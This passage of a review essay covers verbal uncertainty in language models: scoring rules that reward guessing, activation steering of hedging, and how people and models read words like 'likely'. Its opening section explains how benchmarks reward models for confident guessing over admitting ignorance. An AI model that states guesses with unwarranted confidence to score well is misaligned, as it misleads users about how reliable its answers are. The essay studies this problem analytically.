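which beats 0 whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses at everything will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits what it does not know. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to rate replies from 1 to 10 and may rate an admission of ignorance below a reply with invented facts.

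They propose to state a confidence target t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, still with 0 for "I don't know". The expected score of an answer becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure should then abstain, since answering has an expected score of −0.6, while a model that is 90% sure should answer and can expect 0.6.

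Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring is sound, but it covers only the choice between answering and abstaining. They acknowledge that hedging is another way to signal uncertainty but leave it out of their analysis. A grader that checks only for the right name gives "probably Alex van Warmerdam" the same point as "Alex van Warmerdam", so the hedge doesn't affect the score. A hedge lowers the score when the grader is a language model that marks down hedging words, and Kalai and colleagues list four of their ten benchmarks as using language models for at least some of the grading. Their remedy has the same limit, because a confidence target rewards a model for choosing correctly between answering and abstaining but not for saying "probably" when it answers.

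The claim that benchmarks shape how models hedge is an inference. It assumes that developers tune their models for benchmark scores, or choose between versions by those scores, enough to affect the wording of ordinary answers. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare the results. The other proposed causes also lack a direct test. Experiments show that several graders and one reward model penalize weakeners, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor the grading study removed the penalty from a model's training to see whether it then hedged more.

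### A direction inside models for sounding uncertain

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead intervened on the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ji and colleagues found a direction in this space that controls how uncertain an answer sounds.

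To find it, they used a prompt designed to elicit uncertainty and collected several answers to each of many factual questions. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored how uncertain the answers sounded. Ji and colleagues then took the questions with the most uncertain-sounding answers and those with the most certain-sounding ones, averaged the activations at the last token of the question within each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

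r = (average activation, uncertain group) − (average activation, certain group)

After scaling r to length 1, they could add any amount α of it to the activations while the model wrote its answer:

new activation = activation + α × r

Answers sounded less certain with a positive α and more certain with a negative one. This worked in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5), although the effect was weaker in Qwen2.5. A direction computed from one set of questions also worked on two other sets. Because r comes from activations at the end of the question, a model's internal state holds information about how uncertain the answer will sound before the model writes the first word.

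Ji and colleagues measured the correlation between how uncertain a model's answers sounded and their semantic entropy, which is the spread of meanings among sampled answers. The correlation averaged only about 0.3 in the three smaller models and 0.60 in Llama-3.1-70B. The low values are partly due to how semantic entropy works. If a model replies "I don't know" every time, it sounds very uncertain, but its semantic entropy is low because all the replies mean the same thing. The lowest correlation, 0.05, came from the smaller Llama model on a question set where it refused to answer 43% of the time.

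They then used r to correct the mismatch. When a detector flagged an answer as probably wrong, they added more of r the further semantic entropy exceeded the uncertainty in the wording. Averaged over three question sets, the shares of all answers changed as follows:

| Model | Confident errors, before | Confident errors, after | All errors, after | Refusals, before and after | Correct, before and after |
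|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% | 22.3% | 25.7% | 19.1%, 27.9% | 48.5%, 46.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% | 29.1% | 35.4% | 7.8%, 21.2% | 45.3%, 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 16.2%, 22.1% | 35.7%, 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% | 23.5% | 27.0% | 6.1%, 10.1% | 64.1%, 62.9% |

Ji and colleagues treat every error before the intervention as confident, because answers that sounded uncertain without being refusals were rare. After the intervention, the total error rate exceeds the confident error rate by 3.4 to 8.5 percentage points, and this gap consists of wrong answers that carried a warning. Across the four models, slightly more than half of the drop in confident errors came from fewer errors overall, mostly because the models refused more often. The method therefore produces refusals at least as much as it produces hedges. The direction may mix the two, since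 refusals also score as highly uncertain.

A control experiment supports the claim that the direction matters. Ji and colleagues repeated the correction in the smaller Llama model, replacing r with random directions of the same strength. On two of the question sets, the random directions reduced confident errors a little over a third as much as r did. On the third, TriviaQA, they reduced them about three quarters as much (from 23.3% to 20.1%, against 19.0% with r), so r added little there.

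The results suggest that the shortage of hedges is partly a matter of style. Ji and colleagues made the models sound less certain without teaching them new facts, and Zhou and colleagues got more markers out of their models by asking for them. Neither method would have worked if the models couldn't produce hedges. But style and certainty are related, with a correlation of 0.60 in the largest model, and experiments on short factual answers are weak evidence about long replies. The experiments also don't show which stage of training set the default. Ji and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models. Comparing where a base model and its RLHF version usually lie along the direction would test Zhou and colleagues' explanation more directly.

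### Hedges that carry little information

If models hedged every answer, correct and incorrect answers would sound equally doubtful, and the hedges would tell readers nothing. Some of the hedging that models already do is similarly uninformative. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays written by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 150 essays written by people. Bakhshi distinguishes wording that limits a claim or ties it to evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but does neither. A typical example is a general remark about how complex an issue is. The models' essays contained about twice as much performed hesitancy as the human essays.

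Part of the excess may come from the prompt, which told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. The human essays were existing articles written without those instructions. The finding also concerns argumentative essays, where much of the hesitancy is not attached to any claim a reader could check. A model can hedge too much in such essays and still hedge too little in factual answers.

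Even in factual answers, unprompted hedges are a weak signal. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and the wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. When an answer either has a hedge or does not, AUROC depends only on the gap between two rates:

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) / 2

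With rates of 24.7% and 11.1%, this gives about 0.57. The paper's figure is slightly different because it also counts assertive wording as a separate level. If the models' hedging rate rose by 20 percentage points for both right and wrong answers, the result would be the same. More hedging helps only if the rate rises more for wrong answers than for right ones.

The models in the same study mostly didn't hedge even when a question was ambiguous. Some questions left out what they referred to, so a model had to guess what the user meant in order to answer. These answers were wrong 52.0% of the time. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They stated what they had assumed or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of 471 answers to the incomplete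 questions.

Even a model that hedged more readily could choose the wrong words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of simulated forecasts. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was, so reluctance to hedge played no part. They usually chose the same phrase when given the same forecast again, but their choices often failed to follow the order of the underlying numbers, especially for certainty. Supplying the key statistics directly did not solve the problem, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues attributed it to the step of turning numbers into words. Their score also penalizes a model for leaving some of the phrases unused, so part of the apparent failure may reflect a narrow vocabulary. The models were also describing forecasts they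 had been given, which is a different task from judging their own answers.

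## What probabilities people read into hedging words

A hedging word informs readers only if they take it to mean roughly what the writer meant. Psychologists have been asking people what probabilities they attach to such words since the 1960s, and researchers who grade language models' hedges now use their results.

### Measuring a reading

The simplest way to measure what probability a word like "likely" expresses is to ask people for a number from 0% to 100% and average their answers. Since most people would accept more than one number, some researchers ask for a range instead. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, 1989) compared both methods with a reverse task, in which people chose the expressions that suited each multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%. The three methods gave very similar results.

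A finer version of the range method records how well each probability fits a word, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Psychologists call the result a membership function. They can approximate it from three answers, the lowest acceptable probability L, the best one B and the highest one U, by joining them with straight lines:

fit(x) = (x − L) / (B − L) for x between L and B

fit(x) = (U − x) / (U − B) for x between B and U

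The fit is 0 outside the range. If someone answers 55%, 70% and 90% for "likely", the fit is ⅓ at 60% and ½ at 80%.

Rating scales are harder to interpret. Wesson and Pulford (2009) had people rate expressions of confidence from 1 to 7. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, converted each rating r to a probability of (r − 1)/6, so a 5 became 67%. If the bottom of the scale means "not at all confident", this conversion is wrong, because it turns a lack of confidence into 0%, which is certainty that the answer is false. The resulting list gives "don't know" a probability of 43%, although on its own the phrase is an abstention. The problem matters for chatbots because the values for phrases they use to describe their own confidence seem to come from these ratings. "I think it's" is listed at 63% and "I'm not sure, but it may be" at 53%, each based on 96 ratings,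 whereas the value for "likely" is based on more than 2,000 judgments.

All these methods assume that a hedge stands for a probability. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) asked instead which outcomes people associate with each word. People given a spread of scores tended to use "possible" for the highest ones and "certain" for the lowest. The top score may be very rare, so someone can translate "possible" as 40% when a researcher asks for a number, yet use it for an outcome with a 5% chance.

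### Average readings

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected averages for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, doctors, science writers and others. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 articles from 1967 to 2018 and analysed the 35 expressions that at least four of them covered. Duan and colleagues merged those pooled results with three individual studies into a list of 115 expressions. The table takes values from all three collections. The figure for "possible" is Mosteller and Youtz's average as given in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), which used it as a benchmark for language models.

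| Expression | Average reading (95% interval for the average) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 98% | Mosteller and Youtz |
| Certain | 95% | Mosteller and Youtz |
| Definite | 94.8% (90.4–99.2) | Vogel and colleagues |
| Almost certain | 92% | Duan and colleagues |
| Very likely | 85% | Duan and colleagues |
| Likely | 66% | Duan and colleagues |
| Reasonably possible | 62.2% (58.3–66.1) | Vogel and colleagues |
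| Perhaps | 50.1% (43.1–57.0) | Vogel and colleagues |
| Possible | about 37% | Mosteller and Youtz |
| Unlikely | 20% | Duan and colleagues |
| Very unlikely | 12% | Duan and colleagues |
| Impossible | 7.2% (0.2–14.3) | Vogel and colleagues |

The intervals, calculated from the standard errors that Vogel and colleagues report, show how precisely the studies estimate the average, not how much people differ. A large study could estimate an average of 70% with a narrow interval even if half its participants read the word as 50% and the other half as 90%.

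Differences of a few points between sources mean little. Mosteller and Youtz put "impossible" at 1% instead of 7%, but answers can't go below 0%, so mistakes can only raise the average, and a few people misreading the question would be enough to explain the gap. The merged list also differs from its own sources, giving "reasonably possible" 50% where Vogel and colleagues found 62%. In Vogel and colleagues' results, the largest gap between neighbouring expressions is between "perhaps" (50%) and "reasonably possible" (62%), which leaves a writer who is 56% sure without a common phrase for it.

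Mosteller and Youtz found a simple rule for modifiers: "very" or a negation roughly halves the distance to the relevant end of the scale. Suppose "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points from the top. The rule then gives

very likely = 100 − 30/2 = 85%

unlikely = 30/2 = 15%

very unlikely = 15/2 = 7.5%

"Likely" and "unlikely" therefore add up to 85%, not 100%, and the two "very" phrases add up to 92.5%. Petridis and colleagues got 85% and 93% from Mosteller and Youtz's averages. "Unlikely" is therefore stronger than "likely", meaning that people place it further from 50%. Reagan and colleagues reached the same conclusion for most pairs, though not for phrases built on "chance". A program that calculated the probability for "unlikely" by subtracting the one for "likely" from 100% would get a number about 15 points too high.

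### Disagreement between people

Individual readings vary far more than the averages. In Reagan and colleagues' study, people's estimates for "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. Beyth-Marom (1982) found that the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, a 2019 survey, the middle half ran only from 65% to 75% for "likely" and from 90% to 98% for "almost certain". People disagree least about phrases that suggest an obvious number. For "about even", every answer in the middle half was 50%.

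Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes a much larger quiz, with over 5,000 participants and 150,000 judgments. "Realistic possibility" produced the most varied estimates, although British officials define it as a chance of 40% to 50%. Age and country made little difference. Americans' estimates, for example, were only about 1.03 times as high as Britons'. Participants also rounded heavily, as language models do. More than half of their estimates were multiples of ten, and almost a third ended in five.

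One person's readings vary much less. Vogel and colleagues cite Dhami and Wallsten (2005), who argue that each person has a fairly stable private vocabulary of probability words. People mostly agree on how to rank the words but disagree on the numbers. In one comparison, British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions similarly but gave them quite different values. People agree less on how to rank near-synonyms. Kucharski's participants split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveys the higher probability.

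The distinction matters because averaging removes a person's random variation but not a lasting difference between two people. Suppose a model writes "likely" on 100 answers and 70 of them are right. Dana reads the word as 55% every time and Lee reads it as 85%. Their average reading is 70%, so a researcher who scored the model with that average would find it perfectly calibrated, but Dana would underestimate the model's accuracy on these answers by 15 points and Lee would overestimate it by the same amount.

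Dana and Lee would also act differently. Suppose checking an answer costs $1 and relying on a wrong one costs $4. Dana expects an unchecked answer to cost 0.45 × $4 = $1.80 and checks them all, for $100 in total. Lee expects it to cost 0.15 × $4 = $0.60 and checks none. Since 30 answers are wrong, Lee pays $120. If the model had written "70%", both could have worked out that an unchecked answer costs $1.20 on average and that checking is worthwhile.

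People seldom notice that they disagree about what hedging words mean. Brun and Teigen (1988) asked doctors for a probability range that would contain 90% of other doctors' readings of a phrase. Across 14 phrases, the ranges contained less than 65% of those readings on average. In a similar task, auditors' ranges contained only 56% (Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson, 1994). Someone who uses "likely" to mean 60% has little reason to add the number if they think everyone else means 60% too.

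### What moves a reading

The probability people read into a hedging word depends partly on the event it describes. Weber and Hilton (1990) studied the effects of how common people think an event is (its base rate) and how severe it would be. People read a higher probability into the same word when they think the event is more common. For example, "rain is likely" suggests a higher probability in a wet month than in a dry one, because readers combine the forecaster's word with what they already expect.

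People also tend to read a higher probability into a hedging word when the outcome is severe. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) asked people to imagine a doctor telling them they would "possibly" develop a condition, and people inferred a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia. Their explanation is that a listener may suspect the doctor of softening bad news out of politeness, and so adjusts the probability upward. Severe conditions are often rare, so the effects of severity and base rate can oppose each other.

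Researchers have reached different but compatible conclusions about how much context matters overall. Mosteller and Youtz judged its effects mild and the averages stable enough to support a standard code. Vogel and colleagues found statistically significant differences between studies for 29 of their 35 expressions, and warned that they had pooled medical, financial and neutral settings. Pooling many participants makes even small differences statistically significant, and a shift that barely changes the average can still be large for one reader and one event. For a chatbot's user, the nearest equivalent of the base rate is probably the user's own opinion of the answer. "Probably Canberra" should sound more certain to someone who already suspected Canberra than to someone who would have said Sydney.

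Negative wording can affect both the probability people infer and the outcome they focus on. In Duan and colleagues' list, "a small chance" is at 29%, "unlikely" at 20% and "not much chance" at 16%. Even phrases that convey the same probability can draw attention to different outcomes, a property Teigen and Brun (1995) call direction. "There is a small chance that it will work" makes people think of reasons why it might work, while "it is unlikely to work" makes them think of reasons why it might not. A patient could translate both as 20% and still be more willing to try the treatment after hearing the first.

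Smithson and others, cited by Petridis and colleagues, found that negative phrases also produce more scattered numerical readings, even after allowing for any shift in the average. This is a problem for anyone who wants to warn readers about a doubtful answer, since negative phrases express doubt.

"Possible" is a special case because few people's readings are near the average. According to Petridis and colleagues, one group reads it as close to 0% and another as close to 50%. If the groups' readings were exactly 5% and 50%, an average of 37% would put about 71% of people in the higher group and nobody within ten points of the average. Both readings are reasonable, since "possible" can mean either that the event is merely not ruled out or that it is a serious prospect. A number or a longer phrase such as "possible but improbable" removes the ambiguity.

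### Attempts to fix the meanings

In 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office, had about 65% in mind. His colleagues had all approved the text, but when he asked for their figures, they ranged from 20% to 80%. Collins's *Words of estimative probability* recounts that Kent concluded the analysts should have used numbers.

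Kent proposed a scale that tied a few phrases to ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the American intelligence agencies later adopted scales of their own, the latter in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, drew up another from Vogel and colleagues' averages to train language models. The same words cover different ranges on each:

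| Scale | "Likely" | "Very likely" | "Unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | 63–87% ("probable") | 87–99% ("almost certain") | 20–40% ("probably not") |
| IPCC, 2007 report | above 66% | above 90% | below 33% |
| ICD 203 | 55–80% | 80–95% | 20–45% |
| Eikema and colleagues | 55–70% | 80–90% | 20–30% |

Only probabilities between 66% and 70% count as "likely" or "probable" on all four scales. American intelligence analysts would call an 85% chance "very likely", but climate scientists would call it only "likely". The IPCC's categories also overlap, because "likely" covers everything above 66%, including the range above 90% that counts as "very likely". An IPCC "likely" could therefore mean 95%, although readers would expect the IPCC to use the stronger term if it could.

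Designers of a scale can base the borders between words on how people already read them, by placing each border where the membership functions of two neighboring words cross. Suppose the fit of "likely" peaks at 70% and falls in a straight line to zero at 85%, while the fit of "very likely" rises in a straight line from zero at 70% to its peak at 85%. The lines cross at 77.5%, so the border goes there. Readers have less to unlearn with a scale built this way, but it still cannot match every reader when people interpret the same words differently.

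Readers may not follow a published scale when they interpret hedging words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed members of the public sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the phrases were meant to convey. Their answers for both "very likely" and "very unlikely" were closer to 50% than the IPCC's scale specifies, and varied with their views on climate change. When the numerical range was printed next to the phrase, the answers were closer to the scale and differed less from person to person. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages.

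Readers' interpretations of hedging words match the official ranges more often when the numbers appear in the sentence itself. *Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and Wills) tested four ways of presenting the ICD 203 scale on 924 people. One group saw only words, a second could open the full scale in a new window, a third could see a phrase's range by moving the mouse over it, and a fourth read the range in brackets within the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". With words alone, 32% of interpretations fell within the official range. With the numbers in brackets, 66% did, and the other two formats brought no substantial improvement over words alone.

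A third of the readings therefore fell outside the range printed in the sentence. Some participants were presumably careless. Others may have reported how likely they thought the event was instead of what the writer meant, which would fit the link between climate views and readings in Budescu and colleagues' experiment. Readers can still doubt a forecast after a printed range has shown them what the word means.

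A fixed vocabulary could also leave out the words that people interpret least consistently. The systematic review *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* found five terms that patients and health professionals interpret consistently. Petridis and colleagues list five terms that earlier studies supported: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The list includes "possible", which shows that agreement between studies is a weak test of whether readers agree. If every study has the same mix of people who read a word as a low probability and people who read it as a high one, the studies' averages will match even though the readers disagree.

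### Giving words and receiving numbers

People seldom use numbers to state probabilities, even though numbers may prevent misunderstandings. Lenhardt and colleagues (2020) found that 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts in the US National Weather Service's tweets used words. In an experiment by Erev and Cohen (1990), experts judged the chances of events in basketball games, and other people used those judgments to evaluate gambles. Most of the experts preferred to give their judgments in words, while most of the people who used them preferred numbers. Erev and Cohen called this the preference paradox. Vogel and colleagues cite a similar split in medicine, where doctors preferred to state probabilities in words and patients preferred to receive them as numbers.

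A speaker who says "likely" avoids claiming more precision than the evidence allows and is harder to prove wrong, but a listener who has to act needs something definite enough to weigh against the consequences of a mistake. *Talking probabilities* (Renooij and Witteman, 1999) addresses experts' unwillingness to give numerical probabilities for computer models that calculate with them. It proposes adding verbal expressions to the numerical scale so that experts can use either.

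In *Do People Really Prefer Verbal Probabilities?*, Juanchich and Sirota (2020) challenged the speakers' half of the paradox, the claim that people prefer to state probabilities in words. There are good reasons to doubt that claim. The weather tweets show a habit, which may come from an institution's house style, rather than a preference. Someone who generally prefers words may still want a number when describing a known frequency, such as a machine's failure rate, or when the listener has asked for precision. Someone with only a vague impression may choose a word because no number comes to mind. The paradox is best treated as a common pattern in particular settings, not a fixed trait of speakers and listeners.

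For chatbots, the evidence about listeners matters more than the evidence about speakers, because developers can have a model use either words or numbers, even if human experts dislike using numbers. But people who say they prefer numbers may not make better decisions with them, so experiments on how people rely on AI answers have to test that separately.

### The case for words

Hedging words can express things that a bare percentage leaves out, such as whether the listener should be hopeful or cautious. A doctor who thinks a treatment has a 30% chance of helping could encourage hope by saying "there's a chance it will help" or caution by saying "it's doubtful that it will help." This is useful when the speaker knows what the listener ought to consider, but it also lets a speaker mislead the listener without stating a false probability. Numbers do not fully prevent this, because "at least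 30%" sounds more hopeful than "no more than 30%."

Hedging words are also vague, which suits some kinds of uncertainty better than others. Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, argue that any account of how people handle uncertainty has to consider the type of event, the nature of the uncertainty and the purpose for which people need the information. The chance of rolling a six on a fair die is exactly one in six, and "unlikely" would lose that precision. For a half-remembered date, "probably" and a numerical range both avoid the false precision of "68%". Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews verbal phrases together with ranges such as "1–4 mm of rain", which are imprecise but still give the reader limits. "Between 50% and 80%" shows readers how imprecise the estimate is, whereas readers of "probably" have to guess.

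The strongest reason to keep hedging words is that they can show what kind of evidence is behind a claim. "Apparently" suggests a report from someone else, "it should be" suggests an inference, and "if I remember rightly" suggests memory. This helps the user know what to check. The words can also be combined with a number, as in "If I remember rightly, it was 1908 (about 70%)." But they help only if the writer chose them to show the kind of evidence. A language model may write "apparently" because the word is common in similar sentences, and a reader cannot tell from the word alone whether the claim is based on a report.

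## What probabilities models read into hedging words

Language models interpret hedges when they summarize reports in which experts call an outcome "likely", and when researchers use them to score the hedges in other models' answers. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) found that hedges had very little influence on two early models, GPT-2 and a version of RoBERTa, until the models had extra training on problems that depended on hedges. Later models can assign probabilities to hedges without special training.

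### Nineteen models and eleven expressions

Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5, on 11 expressions for which Mosteller and Youtz had published human averages. In the basic prompt, they asked how probable an event described by the expression was and allowed only a whole number from 0 to 100 as a reply. Each model answered ten times per expression. Some models had read the scale backwards in early trials, so the researchers explained in the prompt that 0 means the event will definitely not happen, 50 is a coin flip and 100 means it definitely will.

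The models ranked the words in the same order as people do. They also gave almost identical numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but this is weak evidence of understanding because the prompt practically defines those three points. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed most about this word. People split between a low reading and one near 50, so a model that answers 51 agrees with many of them.

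Most of the other words also got somewhat higher numbers from the models than from people. One result is that the models' numbers for opposites come closer to adding up to 100:

| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible + certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.9 |
| Very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 2.7 |
| Improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 | 7.3 |
| Unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 | 10.7 |

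People's sums fall short of 100, so raising the number for either word brings the total closer to 100, whether or not models treat opposites more logically. The last column is the sum of the two upward shifts, which average about five points for "unlikely" and "likely". That is small compared with the differences between individual people.

Petridis and colleagues found that models gave significantly higher numbers than people did for both positive and negative expressions. Their abstract describes a systematic upward bias for negative expressions such as "unlikely", but their evidence that the shift is larger for these is weak. The extra shift averaged 2.1 points, with a median of 0.9, and was at best borderline significant. It was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. In the text, Petridis and colleagues call the asymmetry "suggestive rather than established".

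When the prompt asked for an explanation, most models' answers became more stable, but the models agreed less with one another. Some explanations showed misunderstandings. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes rated "impossible" at 50% because it had no context, and once at 90% because it had reversed the scale. GPT-OSS-20B once rated "almost certain" at 1% because it was estimating how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. Several larger models became less consistent about "possible" when asked to explain their answers. They may have been switching between the two common readings, but ten answers per word are too few to tell.

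### From a number to a word and back

A model can assign sensible numbers to hedging words and still choose words that don't match those numbers when asked to describe a probability. Petridis and colleagues tested for this with roundtrips. They gave a model a number, such as 72, and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The error is the difference between the two numbers. Each model made 150 roundtrips, five for each of 30 randomly drawn starting numbers, a few of which were duplicates.

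Three baselines help to interpret the average error. Two unrelated random numbers between 0 and 100 are 33.3 points apart on average. A model that always came back to 50 would do better, with an error of 25, although it would be ignoring the starting number completely. At the other end, a model with a small vocabulary must make some error even if it is perfectly consistent. If it returns only k different numbers, spaced evenly, each one covers a stretch of the scale 100/k wide. The average distance from the middle of a stretch is a quarter of its width, so

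lowest possible average error = 25 / k

| Model | Different numbers returned (k) | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 1.9 | 7.2 |
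| Gemma 4 26B | 17 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The larger models returned numbers within about five to eight points of their starting numbers. In the GPT-5, Claude and Gemma families, the smallest version did worst. Four models did worse than if they had always answered 50, but their answers weren't necessarily random, since random answers spread over the whole scale can produce even larger errors. To test for this, Petridis and colleagues shuffled each model's returned numbers among its starting numbers 5,000 times and checked how often the shuffled numbers were as accurate as the model's own. Only Mistral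 7B was clearly indistinguishable from chance, while Llama 3 8B was borderline.

Small models failed in different ways. Gemma 4 8B used about three different phrases in five attempts to put the same number into words, but it often converted them back to roughly the right value. GPT-5.4 nano chose its phrases more consistently and erred mainly when converting them back to numbers.

The lowest possible error is only a rough guide because an erratic model tends to return more distinct numbers, which lowers its supposed minimum. The test also measures only consistency. A model that translated 70% as "unlikely" and "unlikely" back to 70% would pass, even though readers would misunderstand it. The models could also answer with any short phrase, and one such as "a one-in-four chance" would have preserved the exact number.

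### When the model has a view of its own

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's own belief about a claim affects how it reads someone else's hedge. They began with claims that nobody could check, such as one in which Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, and asked 94 people and ten models how probable the claim was from the speaker's point of view.

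Each answer's score was the percentage of human responses that gave the same number for that hedge. Individual people averaged 17.6%, and seven of the ten models scored significantly higher, with Gemini highest at 25.4%. These scores don't show that the models understood the hedges better than people do, because someone who always gave the most common number would score 27.6%, and models vary their answers much less than a crowd does.

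Belem and colleagues then attached the hedges to trivia statements that were plainly true or false. If Maria thinks it is likely that the capital of Peru is Lima, the number a model gives should depend on Maria's confidence, not on whether Lima is the capital. Yet the six models that had agreed best with people gave the same hedges a number 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false. People showed a much smaller difference. The models' gap was largest for "possible", at 49.5 points, perhaps because the word fits so many probabilities that a model's own estimate of whether the statement is true can influence the number more.

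The effect also appeared with 400 more statements from school science questions, where the gap ranged from about 6 to 17 points in every model except the smallest, Gemma 2B. It persisted when Belem and colleagues used the probabilities that three OpenAI models assigned to different answers, instead of only the most likely answer. The gaps were 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT.

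The bias can also affect a model's writing. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies whose authors thought a finding "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and a higher risk of autism. The headlines are weaker evidence than the numbers, because developers may have trained ChatGPT to be careful with false medical claims.

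All ten models date from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues tested much newer models but gave them the hedging words without any claims, so their results can't show whether the bias has disappeared. If it persists, it is a problem for researchers who use models to judge hedged answers.

A prompt can also invite this confusion. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave models statements such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked "with what probability do you think they will launch before us?" This question asks for the model's own estimate, not the meaning of "probably". The model has little information about this unfamiliar event besides the hedge. But one of their longer statements was about whether the moon landing was a hoax, where a low number could mean that the model disagreed with the statement.

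For short statements, Tang and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of the 123 people in the University of Illinois survey. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. These results are compatible with the close match that Petridis and colleagues describe, because Tang and colleagues tested whether the whole spread of answers differed, while Petridis and colleagues mainly compared averages and how the words ranked. GPT-4's median matched people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but differed by 15 points for "likely" and 10 points for "unlikely".

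The language of the prompt affected the probabilities the models gave for some expressions. The median for "highly likely" differed by 10 points between English and Chinese in both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, while the median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. Translation may explain much of the larger shift, since a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". Changing the subject of a sentence between "he" and "she" made almost no difference.

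### Choosing a word for a given risk

Tang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could choose a hedge that fit the data. In one question, they listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked whether the next one would be below 99. Twelve of the 20 were, which suggests a chance of about 60%. GPT-4 had to choose from "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" and "almost certainly not". Both "likely" and "maybe" seem reasonable, so some questions of this kind have no single right answer.

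GPT-4 did better than random guessing on all four consistency measures, but its best result was misleading. It scored almost perfectly on whether its choices moved in the right direction as the probability rose, but it did so by repeating the same choice. Its score fell sharply on a stricter version of the measure that ruled this out. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step significantly improved its score on only one of the four measures.

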